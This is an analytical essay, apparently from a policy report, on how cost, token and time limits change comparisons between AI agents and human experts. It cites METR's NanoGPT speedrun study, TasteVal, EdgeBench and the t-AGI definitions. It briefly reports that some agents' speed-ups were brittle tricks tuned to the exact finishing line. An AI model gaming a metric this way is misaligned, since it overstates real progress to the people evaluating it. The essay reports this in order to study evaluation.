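In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should start afresh instead of continuing a session. They used Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If one group of independent attempts is ten times as large as another, the odds are 10 to 1 that it contains the best answer. Independent attempts therefore gain exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in spending. Four coding agents often beat that rate early in a session but fell below it as they approached 100 million tokens. They were still improving, but fresh starts would have gained more for the same money. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat ten short sessions, and also beat a single long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons.

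Cooperation can also delay a plateau. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues ran 100 copies of a small model on each of 12 automatically scored tasks. When the copies worked alone, the first 50 achieved at least 81% of the total gain. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes, scored 27% higher on average than 100 separate copies. On a formal mathematics task, the best score rose from 19 to 55 out of 100. A tester who tried only separate copies would have seen the curve flatten and wrongly concluded that more computation was useless.

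### What newer models do with a large budget

In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models usually reached higher scores at the cap, with HealthBench the main exception. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while most later ones kept improving. The newer models mainly solved more of the hard tasks and solved them more reliably. They used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks.

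Testing each new generation of models with the same token limit can hide progress. Suppose an old model scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 42% with 10 million, while its successor scores 45% and 62%. The improvement is 5 points at 1 million tokens and 20 points at 10 million. A regulator who kept the lower limit because it was adequate for the old model could miss the point at which AI overtook people.

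Newer models gained clearly more than older ones from each tenfold increase in spending on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the larger cybersecurity benchmark, but not on the other three. They also benefited less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The best way to spend a budget on an older model may waste money on a newer one, so testers have to check it again for each model.

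### Feedback that real work doesn't provide

Telling a model that its answer is wrong prompts it to keep looking. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback made much less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where repeated submissions added 16 points with it and 13 without it.

The higher figure is fair if the system would get similar feedback outside the test. Password cracking and formal proofs come with their own checkers, so a test without feedback would understate what the system can do there. A doctor may wait months to learn that a diagnosis was wrong, and a lawyer may never learn that a different argument would have won. Programmers are somewhere in between, because they can run their own tests but normally can't consult the hidden tests that will decide whether their work is acceptable.

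Even the runs without feedback are scored more leniently than real work. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, although no feedback showed the model which one that was. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often submitted a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

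The main result for a generality threshold should therefore use the earlier safeguard of one final answer, chosen without the answer key. If the job provides a way to check answers, the model should have it too, and the cost of using it should count towards the budget. People taking the test should work under the same conditions.

### How a logarithmic scale makes gains look cheap

Spending curves usually have a logarithmic cost axis, where each step to the right multiplies the cost by ten. Ord criticises this kind of chart in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A straight line on it means costs must grow exponentially to keep the score rising at the same rate, even though the line looks like steady progress.

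An invented system that gains 10 points per tenfold increase shows the problem:

| Cost per task | Score | Cost of each extra point since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | – |
| $10 | 60% | $0.90 |
| $100 | 70% | $9 |
| $1,000 | 80% | $90 |
| $10,000 | 90% | $900 |

These five results form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. An ordinary chart would squeeze the first four into its left-hand tenth, with a long, nearly flat line from the fourth to the fifth.

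In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord reports that training led one of Anthropic's models to use up to 30 times as many reasoning tokens, which added 28 points on a set of hard mathematics problems.

Ord also points out that running a model many times and keeping the best answer often produces a similar straight line, so the line alone is not evidence of a clever method. He would be more impressed by a steeper curve or a higher plateau. He asks developers to test old and new models at overlapping costs so that others can compare them.

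The LessWrong post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* objects that poor returns may not matter if a single $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. This is a good reason to measure the expensive end of the curve, though the costs should still be reported. Those costs may also fall. In January 2025, Ord expected AI to need years, though fewer than six, to beat o3's best ARC-AGI-1 score at a human-level cost. The 2026 contest winner beat that score at a human-level cost in less than two years, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

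Testers still need the logarithmic scale, because a linear one makes the results at low spending unreadable. They can prevent misunderstanding by labelling the axis in dollars and adding the cost of each extra success. If every run used its full allowance, raising the budget from the typical level to the cap would take about 77 million tokens per additional success on FrontierMath and about 5 billion on SWE-Bench Pro. At $1 per million tokens, each additional success would cost about $77 on FrontierMath and about $5,000 on SWE-Bench Pro.

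### Drawing the curve for a threshold test

1. **Choose the range.** Start below the human's cost per task and continue to the cap in the rule. The invented system from earlier would need a range from about $5 to $5,000.
2. **Run every task several times, up to the cap.** Record how much each run had spent when it first reached its score, and why it stopped. One long run then gives a result for every smaller budget. If five runs succeed after $40, $90, $700, never and never, the score is 20% at $50, 40% at $100 and 60% at $1,000. A few separate runs with a $100 limit can show whether the system works differently when it knows that money is short.
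3. **Add tasks before adding repeats.** Runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Bay and Yearick show that n runs per task are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, five runs on each of 100 tasks carry as much information as 167 independent runs, not 500.
4. **Plot the score against cost on a logarithmic scale.** Show the uncertainty, and list the cost of each extra success beside the chart.
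5. **Check the slope over the last doubling.** If the curve looks flat, try dividing the same budget among several attempts, and restart any runs that quit early.
6. **Report a lower bound if the curve is still rising.** If the invented system scores 90% at $2,500 and 92% at $5,000, its slope is almost 7 points per tenfold increase. The tester should report that it scores at least 92% and that the test found no plateau.

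A tester can save money by stopping early and extending the curve with a formula. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that the predicted limit depends on the type of curve the tester chooses, and that the usual margin of error doesn't cover a wrong choice. Suppose a system scores 40%, 50% and 58% at $1, $10 and $100. If each tenfold increase in spending adds 80% as much as the one before, the score will approach 90%. If each adds 2 points less than the one before, the score will stop at 70%. Both formulas fit all three results, but only the first predicts that the system will eventually beat an expert who scores 85%. At $1,000 their predictions differ by only 0.4 points, so the tester would have to spend much more to find out which is right.

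## Comparing humans and machines at every level of spending

People also get better results with more money, so testers can draw a spending curve for them too and compare human and machine performance at each budget. On many tasks, the machine does better at small budgets and the human does better at large ones. METR calls the budget where the human overtakes the machine the expenditure horizon.

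### Where the two curves cross

Let s_A(E) be the score an AI agent reaches after spending E dollars, and s_H(E) the score people reach for the same money. The expenditure horizon is the budget E at which s_A(E) = s_H(E) and beyond which people score higher.

Suppose the job is to make a program run faster. Engineers gain 1% for every $2,500 spent, so s_H(E) = E/2,500. An agent gains 0.6 × ln(1 + E/200) percent, where ln is the natural logarithm. The agent's gains rise quickly at first, then more and more slowly as spending increases.

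| Budget | Engineers' gain | Agent's gain | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.20% | 0.75% | Agent |
| $2,500 | 1.00% | 1.56% | Agent |
| $4,840 | 1.94% | 1.94% | Neither |
| $10,000 | 4.00% | 2.36% | Engineers |

The agent is the better buy below about $4,840 and the engineers are the better buy above it.

The equal-cost rule has a gap because open-ended work has no fixed price per task that could set the machine's budget. Here the same agent beats the engineers on a $2,500 project but loses to them on a $10,000 one, so a drafter applying the rule to such work has to state the size of the project.

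Letting the agent spend more than the engineers helps only near the crossing. The agent needs about $5,400 to match what the engineers achieve for $5,000. It needs $157,000 to match their $10,000 result and $123 million to match their $20,000 result.

### METR's test on a public speed contest

In July 2026, METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 successive records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

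To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The six took about 142 hours and produced speed-ups totalling 9.8%, which is about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. Claude's estimates for the six records were well below the contributors' own, so METR multiplied all of Claude's estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

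Unlike METR's human times for software tasks, these hours include time spent on ideas that failed. But they leave out the time of people who never set a record, and most of the background thinking. One contributor estimated spending about 500 hours on background thinking over a year that produced 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, compared with an average of 24 hours per record in the interviews, so including it could double the human hours.

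METR then gave six AI models one run each, starting from the 78th record. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 H100s available throughout. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Training times vary by chance, so METR repeated the training at least 40 times to check each improvement an agent reported.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvement beyond noise, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's human rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a 4% speed-up. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Several of the other changes were brittle tricks tuned to the exact finishing line. METR's horizons count the whole gain, including the part from changes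 the maintainer would have rejected.

METR thinks its harness wasted money on experiments, but that a more economical one would hardly change the horizons. The agents' curves showed some early gains and then almost none. Once an agent's curve is flat, its horizon is roughly its final gain multiplied by the human price, regardless of how quickly it made that gain. For Opus 4.8, that gives 1.5 × $2,500 = $3,750, close to the measured $3,300.

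The same arithmetic makes the human price very important. METR recalculated the horizons at two other prices.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that the improvement at the crossing should vary less than the dollar figure. For Opus 4.8, this holds when the human price rises from $2,500 but not when it falls. The curves cross at a speed-up of 1.32% when the price is $2,500, 1.44% when it is $10,000, and 0.12% when it is $1,000. The $1,000 price also puts GPT-5.5 ahead. A regulator would need a much more reliable estimate of the human cost than METR had before giving such a number legal effect.

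METR lists other limits. The method suits problems where progress comes in small, regular steps, because one lucky breakthrough can distort either curve. Other AI systems had already contributed to the 78th record, which probably left fewer easy gains. METR also doesn't know whether OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on the contest. The results are already old. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and stronger models have followed.

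The study also leaves out people working with AI, who might beat both people alone and agents alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a training script using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. But the pilot had no group working without AI, so it measures only the benefit of a better model.

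### Other ways to compare the curves

An employer can use both the agent and the engineers on the same project. The agent can make the easy early gains, then hand over when the next dollar would achieve more if spent on the engineers. METR's alternative measure, cost saving, is the money saved by dividing the work this way.

In the worked example, the handover comes at $1,300. By then the agent has gained 1.21%, which would have cost about $3,022 from the engineers, so the saving is $1,722. Between $1,300 and $4,840, the agent's total gain is still larger than the engineers' would be for the same money, but each extra dollar would produce more improvement if spent on the engineers. The calculation assumes that the engineers can still make progress at their usual rate after the agent has made its gains. METR thinks that the cost saving is closer to an agent's economic value, but that the expenditure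 horizon is easier to explain and estimate.

A companion note by METR defines several more measures. The table applies them to the worked example.

| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | What the agent achieves for a stated sum | 1.08% for $1,000 |
| Score at the plateau | What it achieves once more money adds almost nothing | None, because the curve keeps rising |
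| Cost of a fixed score | What the agent spends to reach a stated score | $859 for 1% |
| Expenditure-adjusted score | The free improvement that would be worth as much as using the agent at its best budget | 0.69%, if each 1% is worth $2,500 |
| Human-equivalent expenditure | What people would cost to match the agent's score at a stated budget | $2,690 for the agent's $1,000 |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent still matches people | $4,840 |
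| Cost saving | The most an employer can save by starting with the agent | $1,722 |
| Relative cost at a fixed score | Human cost divided by agent cost | 2.9 for 1%, 0.9 for 2% |

Relative cost is the most useful of these for drafting a cap, because it gives the multiple of the human's cost that the agent needs. Anthropic's clause about replacing researchers "within a factor of 5" requires this ratio to be at least 0.2. At a 2% speed-up, the agent would qualify easily, even though the engineers are slightly cheaper.

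### Whether machines win cheaply or not at all

The more tasks a machine can do only at a higher cost than a person, the more often a budget rule changes the verdict. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that there are few such tasks. He thinks that, broadly, agents either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all.

If he is right, the equal-cost rule and a generous cap would usually agree. Suppose a test covers 100 domains. AI beats people for less money in 60 of them, can't beat them at any price in 35, and can beat them only at a higher price in 5. It wins 60 domains under the equal-cost rule and 65 under the cap, a majority either way. But the choice of rule can matter when the result is close. If the numbers were 48, 47 and 5, AI would win 48 domains under the equal-cost rule and 53 under the cap, so it would have a majority only under the cap.

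Cunningham distinguishes three versions of the claim:

- At every level of spending, 1% more money buys a smaller percentage improvement from agents than from people.
- Agents have a ceiling that is lower than any ceiling people have.
- For each task, agents either cost less than people or can't do it at any price.

He considers the first version the most useful, partly because testing it doesn't take enormous budgets. But only the third would make the choice of budget rule nearly irrelevant. The agent in the worked example fits the first version but not the third, because it can match what the engineers achieve with $10,000 but needs $157,000 to do so.

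Cunningham's note is a short, unfinished draft with little evidence of its own. The reasoning behind it is clearer in a model by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while the agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. After spending x_H on people and x_A on the agent, the share of apples left is

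λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and the agent find the remaining apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar. With spending in thousands of dollars, r_H is 0.1 and r_A is 1.

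| Spending | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 35% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |

The agent's second $1,000 adds much less than its first because most of the easy improvements are gone, so running the agent twice doesn't double the gain. The human and agent curves cross near $5,070, and the agent stays behind at every higher level of spending.

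With these numbers, the best way to spend $10,000 is to put about $1,800 into the agent and the rest into people. Together they pick 71% of the apples, more than either could alone. But if a tester started a new comparison at the handover, the same agent would be behind people at every budget, and its horizon would be $0. Regulators who repeat a threshold test should therefore use problems that earlier agents haven't already worked on, or a capable agent could look useless.

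The NanoGPT results fit this model quite well. So do METR's results on RE-Bench, an earlier set of research tasks, where agents led at small budgets and fell behind at large ones. Kwa and colleagues' finding that most successful runs cost less than a tenth of the human's pay is also consistent with it. But GPT-6 Astra's best result on the ARC Prize games cost about 21 times what people would have been paid, and McFadyen and colleagues found curves that were still rising after tens of millions of tokens. If new abilities tend to start out expensive, as the ARC results suggest, Cunningham's claim is least reliable when AI is first overtaking people in a domain, which is when a threshold test matters most.

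### Experts and models designing experiments

In a more recent test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results, on eight unpublished AI research tasks such as choosing training data. The model being tested described each experiment to a separate coding agent, which wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back. The 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

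Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, within 120 hours of wall-clock time. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, the experimental computing an expert needs to reach a given score divided by what the model needs. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, equivalent to needing about 17 chip hours to match what took an expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed greatly between tasks.

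Opus 5.5 cost $282 a run on average, including chip time and the coding agent. The experts cost $9,123 per attempt, about 32 times as much. The human baseline used the best attempt from about three experts per task, so each baseline result cost roughly $27,000.

On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently scored higher than the experts and cost less. It would therefore win under an equal-cost rule or any higher cap, as the first half of Cunningham's claim predicts.

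The other half, that a machine that loses on a small budget can't win on any budget, remains untested. Opus 4.8 cost about $290 a run and fell slightly short of the experts, with a multiplier of 0.84. The price of one expert attempt would have paid for 31 runs, but Jaffe and Sherburn never combined more than three runs of any model. Opus 4.8 might have won if they had spent as much on it as on an expert.

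Extra spending did improve the result within the range they tested. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. The confidence intervals overlap, but the best estimate moves from a clear loss to a win, so testers who used only the cheapest setting would have reached the opposite verdict. Even at maximum effort, the model cost far less than the human.

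The tasks also suit machines in one respect, because a clear score shows whether each experiment helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts never tried this harder version and might have done worse too, so the lower figure doesn't show that they would have beaten the model.

TasteVal doesn't cover choosing which problem to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among researchers and 50% from guessing. A model can therefore be better than experts at running a research project but worse at choosing one.

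### Why efficiency grew faster than the final score

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of each model's final result, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. These scores doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Opus 5.5 scored 1.14, above the best expert.

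Jaffe and Sherburn don't explain the difference, but diminishing returns would produce it, because many extra hours of computing add little to the score late in a project. A model that does slightly better than an expert at that stage has therefore saved many hours of computing. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30, about three doublings, while the final score rose from 0.70 to 1.14. Each doubling of efficiency added about 0.15 to the score. If that rate continued from the expert's level, the two measures would rise as follows.

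| Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 1.45 |

An eightfold gain in efficiency would improve the final result by only 45%.

Diminishing returns may also explain part of the acceleration in efficiency. Scores climb quickly early in a project, so a large improvement in a weak model's score corresponds to only a small gain in efficiency. From o1 to GPT-5, the final score more than doubled, from 0.22 to 0.53, while the compute multiplier rose only from 0.07 to 0.12. As models approached the experts' level, smaller gains in score corresponded to larger gains in efficiency. Some of the faster doubling since December 2025 could therefore come from the shape of the curves rather than from faster improvement in the models.

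The final score also depends on an arbitrary zero, which is set by a weak solution's result. Suppose lower numbers are better, the weak solution gets 3.0 and the expert gets 2.5. A model must then reach 2.0 to double the expert's score. If the weak solution got 2.6 instead, the model would need only 2.4. Halving the computing needed to reach a given result means the same thing wherever the zero is.

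A test of whether AI outperforms people at a fixed budget should use the final score. By that measure, Opus 5.5 is only modestly ahead of the best expert attempts, and at the lower end of its confidence interval, 1.01, it is barely ahead. A regulator worried about AI speeding up AI research should also look at the compute multiplier, because a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could reach the same results in less than half the time.

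### When the curves stop crossing

If the agent outperforms humans at every budget, no expenditure horizon exists. METR notes that if this became true across leading AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions, including those in companies' safety policies.

Testers first have to rule out that they stopped too early. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign that a longer test would have put the experts ahead, but nobody knows what would happen with $100,000 of expert work per task. Testers should therefore report a lower bound, such as "no crossing up to $9,000". They should also publish both curves. METR's formal definition of the horizon uses the largest budget at which the agent matches people, so an agent that loses every small project and wins every large one would also have no finite horizon.

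As the agent's price per 1% gain approaches that of people, small price changes move the horizon further, until it disappears. Suppose people gain 1% per $2,500, while an agent gains 0.5% almost for free and then 1% per $2,600. The curves cross at $32,500. If the agent's price falls by 2%, to $2,550 per 1%, the crossing moves to $63,750, and at $2,500 there is none. A 2% price cut could therefore trigger a rule that halts training when the horizon passes $50,000.

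Relative cost at a fixed score avoids this problem. In a companion note, METR recommends no single measure but points out that this one still works when agents win at every budget. In the same example, the 2% price cut barely changes the agent's cost of reaching a given score. The ratio fails only when the agent's score is beyond anything people can achieve, because then there is no human cost to compare, but by that point the agent has plainly outperformed people. For open-ended work, a threshold should therefore name a few project sizes, such as $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 of human labour, and limit what the agent may spend to match the human result at each.

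## Setting the time limit

A time limit can apply to wall-clock time, hours of labour or computation, and testers who promise people and machines "the same time" have to specify which. A task that takes 40 hours of labour fills an expert's working week. In that week, an AI system running nonstop has 168 hours, and a hundred copies of it have 16,800. A spending limit restricts labour and computation but not wall-clock time, which needs its own limit.

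Published figures often use labour time. In its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, METR gave each participant eight hours of "active human time". METR also measures time horizons in human hours, so a model with a 10-hour time horizon may finish its tasks in much less than 10 hours. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated from METR's early data that models were about five times faster than people on average.

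### Fast but dear, cheap but slow

Suppose one of 100 changes to a piece of software broke it. To find the faulty change, someone has to rebuild earlier versions and run a one-hour test on each. The method that needs the fewest tests starts with the version halfway through. If that version fails, the fault is in the first half of the changes; otherwise it is in the second. Each test halves the number of changes that could be at fault, so seven tests are enough. But they have to run one after another, because each result determines which version to test next.

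With 99 machines, a tester can check every version at once except the last, which is already known to be broken. The table assumes that each test costs $20 in machine time and that an expert charges $100 an hour and spends ten minutes on each test. It excludes the AI system's own thinking, which would add a little time and money.

| Method | Wall-clock time | Labour | Machine time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
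| Expert, one test at a time | 8 hours 10 minutes | 70 minutes | 7 hours | $257 |
| System, one test at a time | 7 hours | None | 7 hours | $140 |
| System, nine tests at a time | 2 hours | None | 18 hours | $360 |
| System, all 99 tests at once | 1 hour | None | 99 hours | $1,980 |

The system can cost less than the expert or finish in an hour, but not both. A report that combined the time in the last row with the cost in the second would describe a result the system can't achieve. The expert could also rent 99 machines, so a fair test gives both sides the same access to them.

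Adding machines can't bring the time below an hour, because the test itself takes an hour. The same problem arises whenever a step has to wait for an earlier result, such as a chemical reaction or a customer's reply. If a job takes a person P hours of thinking and W hours of waiting, a system that thinks k times as fast needs P/k + W hours. With 80 hours of thinking and 20 of waiting, a system that thinks 100 times as fast finishes in 20.8 hours, which is only 4.8 times faster than the person. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a definition of powerful AI with the caveat that the AI may have to wait for the physical world or for other software.

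Extra copies help even less than faster thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only slightly sooner than one. Groups also spend time dividing up the work and communicating. Testers should therefore report how fast a single copy worked as well as how many copies they ran.

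### RE-Bench and what came after it

In 2024, METR gave human experts and AI agents equal time on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks such as making a program run faster. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, according to Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 they scored about twice as high.

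The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, and no human expert's attempt lasted more than eight hours. Four experts working in parallel could have produced the human result in one working day. That result measures what 32 hours of labour can achieve when people start afresh every eight hours. One expert who continued the same attempt for four days might have done better.

Lifland and Jurkovic give median human scores for five of the seven tasks, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a strong reference solution. The median was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, more than five times as high. People probably spent much of the first two hours learning the code, which an agent can read in minutes. If so, the two-hour test mostly measured how quickly people and agents got started.

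By April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 0.6 when testers kept the best of several attempts, just under the median score for people given eight hours. METR (2026) notes that agents also led at small budgets and people at large ones on PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents try to reproduce published AI research.

Later models have beaten people at longer limits too. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat top human performance on every task in the company's automated AI research suite. On one task, it made a piece of low-level code 399 times faster, compared with 252 times for Opus 4.5. Anthropic still concluded that the model couldn't replace its research staff. As METR points out about the tests of Opus 5, the pass marks in such suites are often what a person achieved in 8 or 40 hours, and a researcher's job involves much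 more than tasks of that length.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal test, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the best human attempts within a 120-hour limit. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. RE-Bench is therefore no longer good evidence that people win when a research task lasts more than a few hours, but it does show that the choice of time limit can change whether AI or people come out ahead.

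### How scores grow with time

ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, measured how agents improve over much longer runs. This research group at the Chinese technology company ByteDance gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including software, scientific problems and professional work. The tasks had taken human experts an average of 57 hours of work, and up to 320. Averaged over many tasks, the best score an agent had reached after t hours closely followed this formula:

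S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the score the agent would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls how sharply the curve rises. Suppose S_max is 60, t_mid is 2 hours, β is 1, and experts score 55.

| Time limit | System's score | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30.0 | Experts |
| 12 hours | 51.4 | Experts |
| 22 hours | 55.0 | Neither |
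| 72 hours | 58.4 | System |

The experts win under a 12-hour limit but lose under a three-day limit. The 12-hour result may soon change, because agents' learning speed has roughly doubled every three months since September 2025. If a new model halved t_mid to one hour and changed nothing else, it would score 55.4 after 12 hours and win.

The formula may save testers some machine time. ByteDance Seed fitted it to the first 6.5 hours of results and predicted the average scores up to 12 hours with a typical error of less than a point. It is a less reliable guide to scores after several weeks, because this prediction only roughly doubled the time and three other S-shaped formulas fit the results almost as well. It also works only for averages, because on single tasks agents often made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly.

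A wall-clock limit penalizes a model when its servers are slow. GPT-5.4's service became less available in the second half of the *EdgeBench* runs, which may partly explain why its scores differed from the forecast. Testers should pause the clock during outages and record how many tokens the system produced per hour.

### Definitions that include time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing a single AGI threshold with a scale based on time. On this scale, a t-AGI is a system that outperforms the majority of human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has a time limit of t. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks like answering questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI at exams and most white-collar tasks, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects or making scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would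 beat experts at nearly everything, since people can almost always divide longer projects into parts.

The time limit applies only to the people. In the discussion below his post, Ngo says he is comparing what AI can do "in any amount of time" with what humans can do in a bounded time. His rule therefore has the problems described earlier for tests that set no limit on the machine. He suggests measuring the computing power the machine uses as a fraction of the world's total, and expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible fraction. But a negligible fraction can still be expensive. If the world had 20 million AI chips, a hundredth of a percent would be 2,000 chips, which would cost $672,000 a week at $2 an hour each.

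One reader objected that experts bring years of preparation to a task that takes them a second. The physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory instantly because he has spent decades studying it. Ngo replied that questions picked to suit one expert's private research would be unfair, and that a task that includes doing the research takes months and should count as long. Testers face the same issue when they choose between a contractor and someone who already knows the code. They have to decide when the clock starts and what each side may study beforehand.

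Ngo also defines a (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people working together for time t. This separates labour from elapsed time. Thirty people working for a day and one person working for 30 days both supply 30 days of labour, but the group can meet a deadline that the individual can't. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year.

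*Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom's distinction between speed, quality and collective superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it isn't faster at ordinary tasks. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. *Speed superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, defines speed superintelligence by comparison with what "a typical human mind can do". A system could meet that definition and still lose to experts in every domain of a test that scores only quality.

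Lifland and Jurkovic define the "superhuman coder" in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, by both its speed and its computing use. An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. These agents must, on average, complete the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

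For a company with 1,000 research engineers and a million chips, that means 30,000 agents on 50,000 chips, or about 1.7 chips per agent. Together they would do as much coding as 900,000 copies of the best engineer. The computing limit prevents the company from qualifying just by using more machines on each task, as in the 99 simultaneous tests. The speed requirement applies to finishing tasks, so waiting time counts. If a task takes the best engineer 30 hours, including three hours of unavoidable waiting, no system can complete it more than ten times as fast.

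The definition covers writing code and implementing experiments, but not choosing which experiments to run. AI would also meet it later than a test of quality alone. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland's median estimate was that AI would take 6.9 months to go from matching human cost and speed to meeting the full requirement, and Jurkovic's was 6 months. Their ranges ran from one month to three or four years.

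### Equal quality at much higher speed

Suppose a system writes research code exactly as well as the best engineer, but 30 times as fast. It would tie with the engineer on a test that scores only quality, so it wouldn't meet a threshold that requires AI to outperform people.

There are good reasons to count a system that only matches human quality but works much faster. A laboratory could use it to do a month's coding in a day, and the people supervising it would fall behind in reading its work. Bostrom also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. A fast system could do the research that produces a better one before a regulator had finished investigating.

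On the other hand, computers have been faster than people at many tasks for decades without causing alarm. A system can also easily gain speed by doing worse work. GPT-5 produced its GDPval drafts 90 times as fast as the experts but lost most of the comparisons. If much of a job is waiting, a system that thinks 30 times as fast as a person may finish only slightly sooner. A rule that counts ties also needs a definition of a tie, which invites disputes over small differences in score.

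A shared deadline partly accounts for the system's speed. If a human engineer has a day, the system also has a day, in which it can write 30 versions, test them and submit the best one. If extra time improves the work, the system's speed will raise its score and it will win outright. A tie then means either that extra time didn't help or that both had reached the maximum score.

Speed should break those remaining ties only in domains where finishing sooner gives someone power over others, such as AI research or breaking into computer networks, and not in domains such as writing a will or designing a kitchen. The threshold should be a multiple of human speed, as in the superhuman coder definition, and testers should measure speed over the whole task, including waiting and checking.

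### Wins that take weeks

A system may also beat people only after running for three weeks. This delay hardly matters for much of the work that worries regulators. A proof that took three weeks to find is as valid as one that took an hour, and an attacker who spends months preparing can wait for a better plan. The delay may also shrink quickly. If agents keep doubling their speed every three months, a task that takes three weeks now will take about five days in six months, apart from any steps that involve waiting for outside events.

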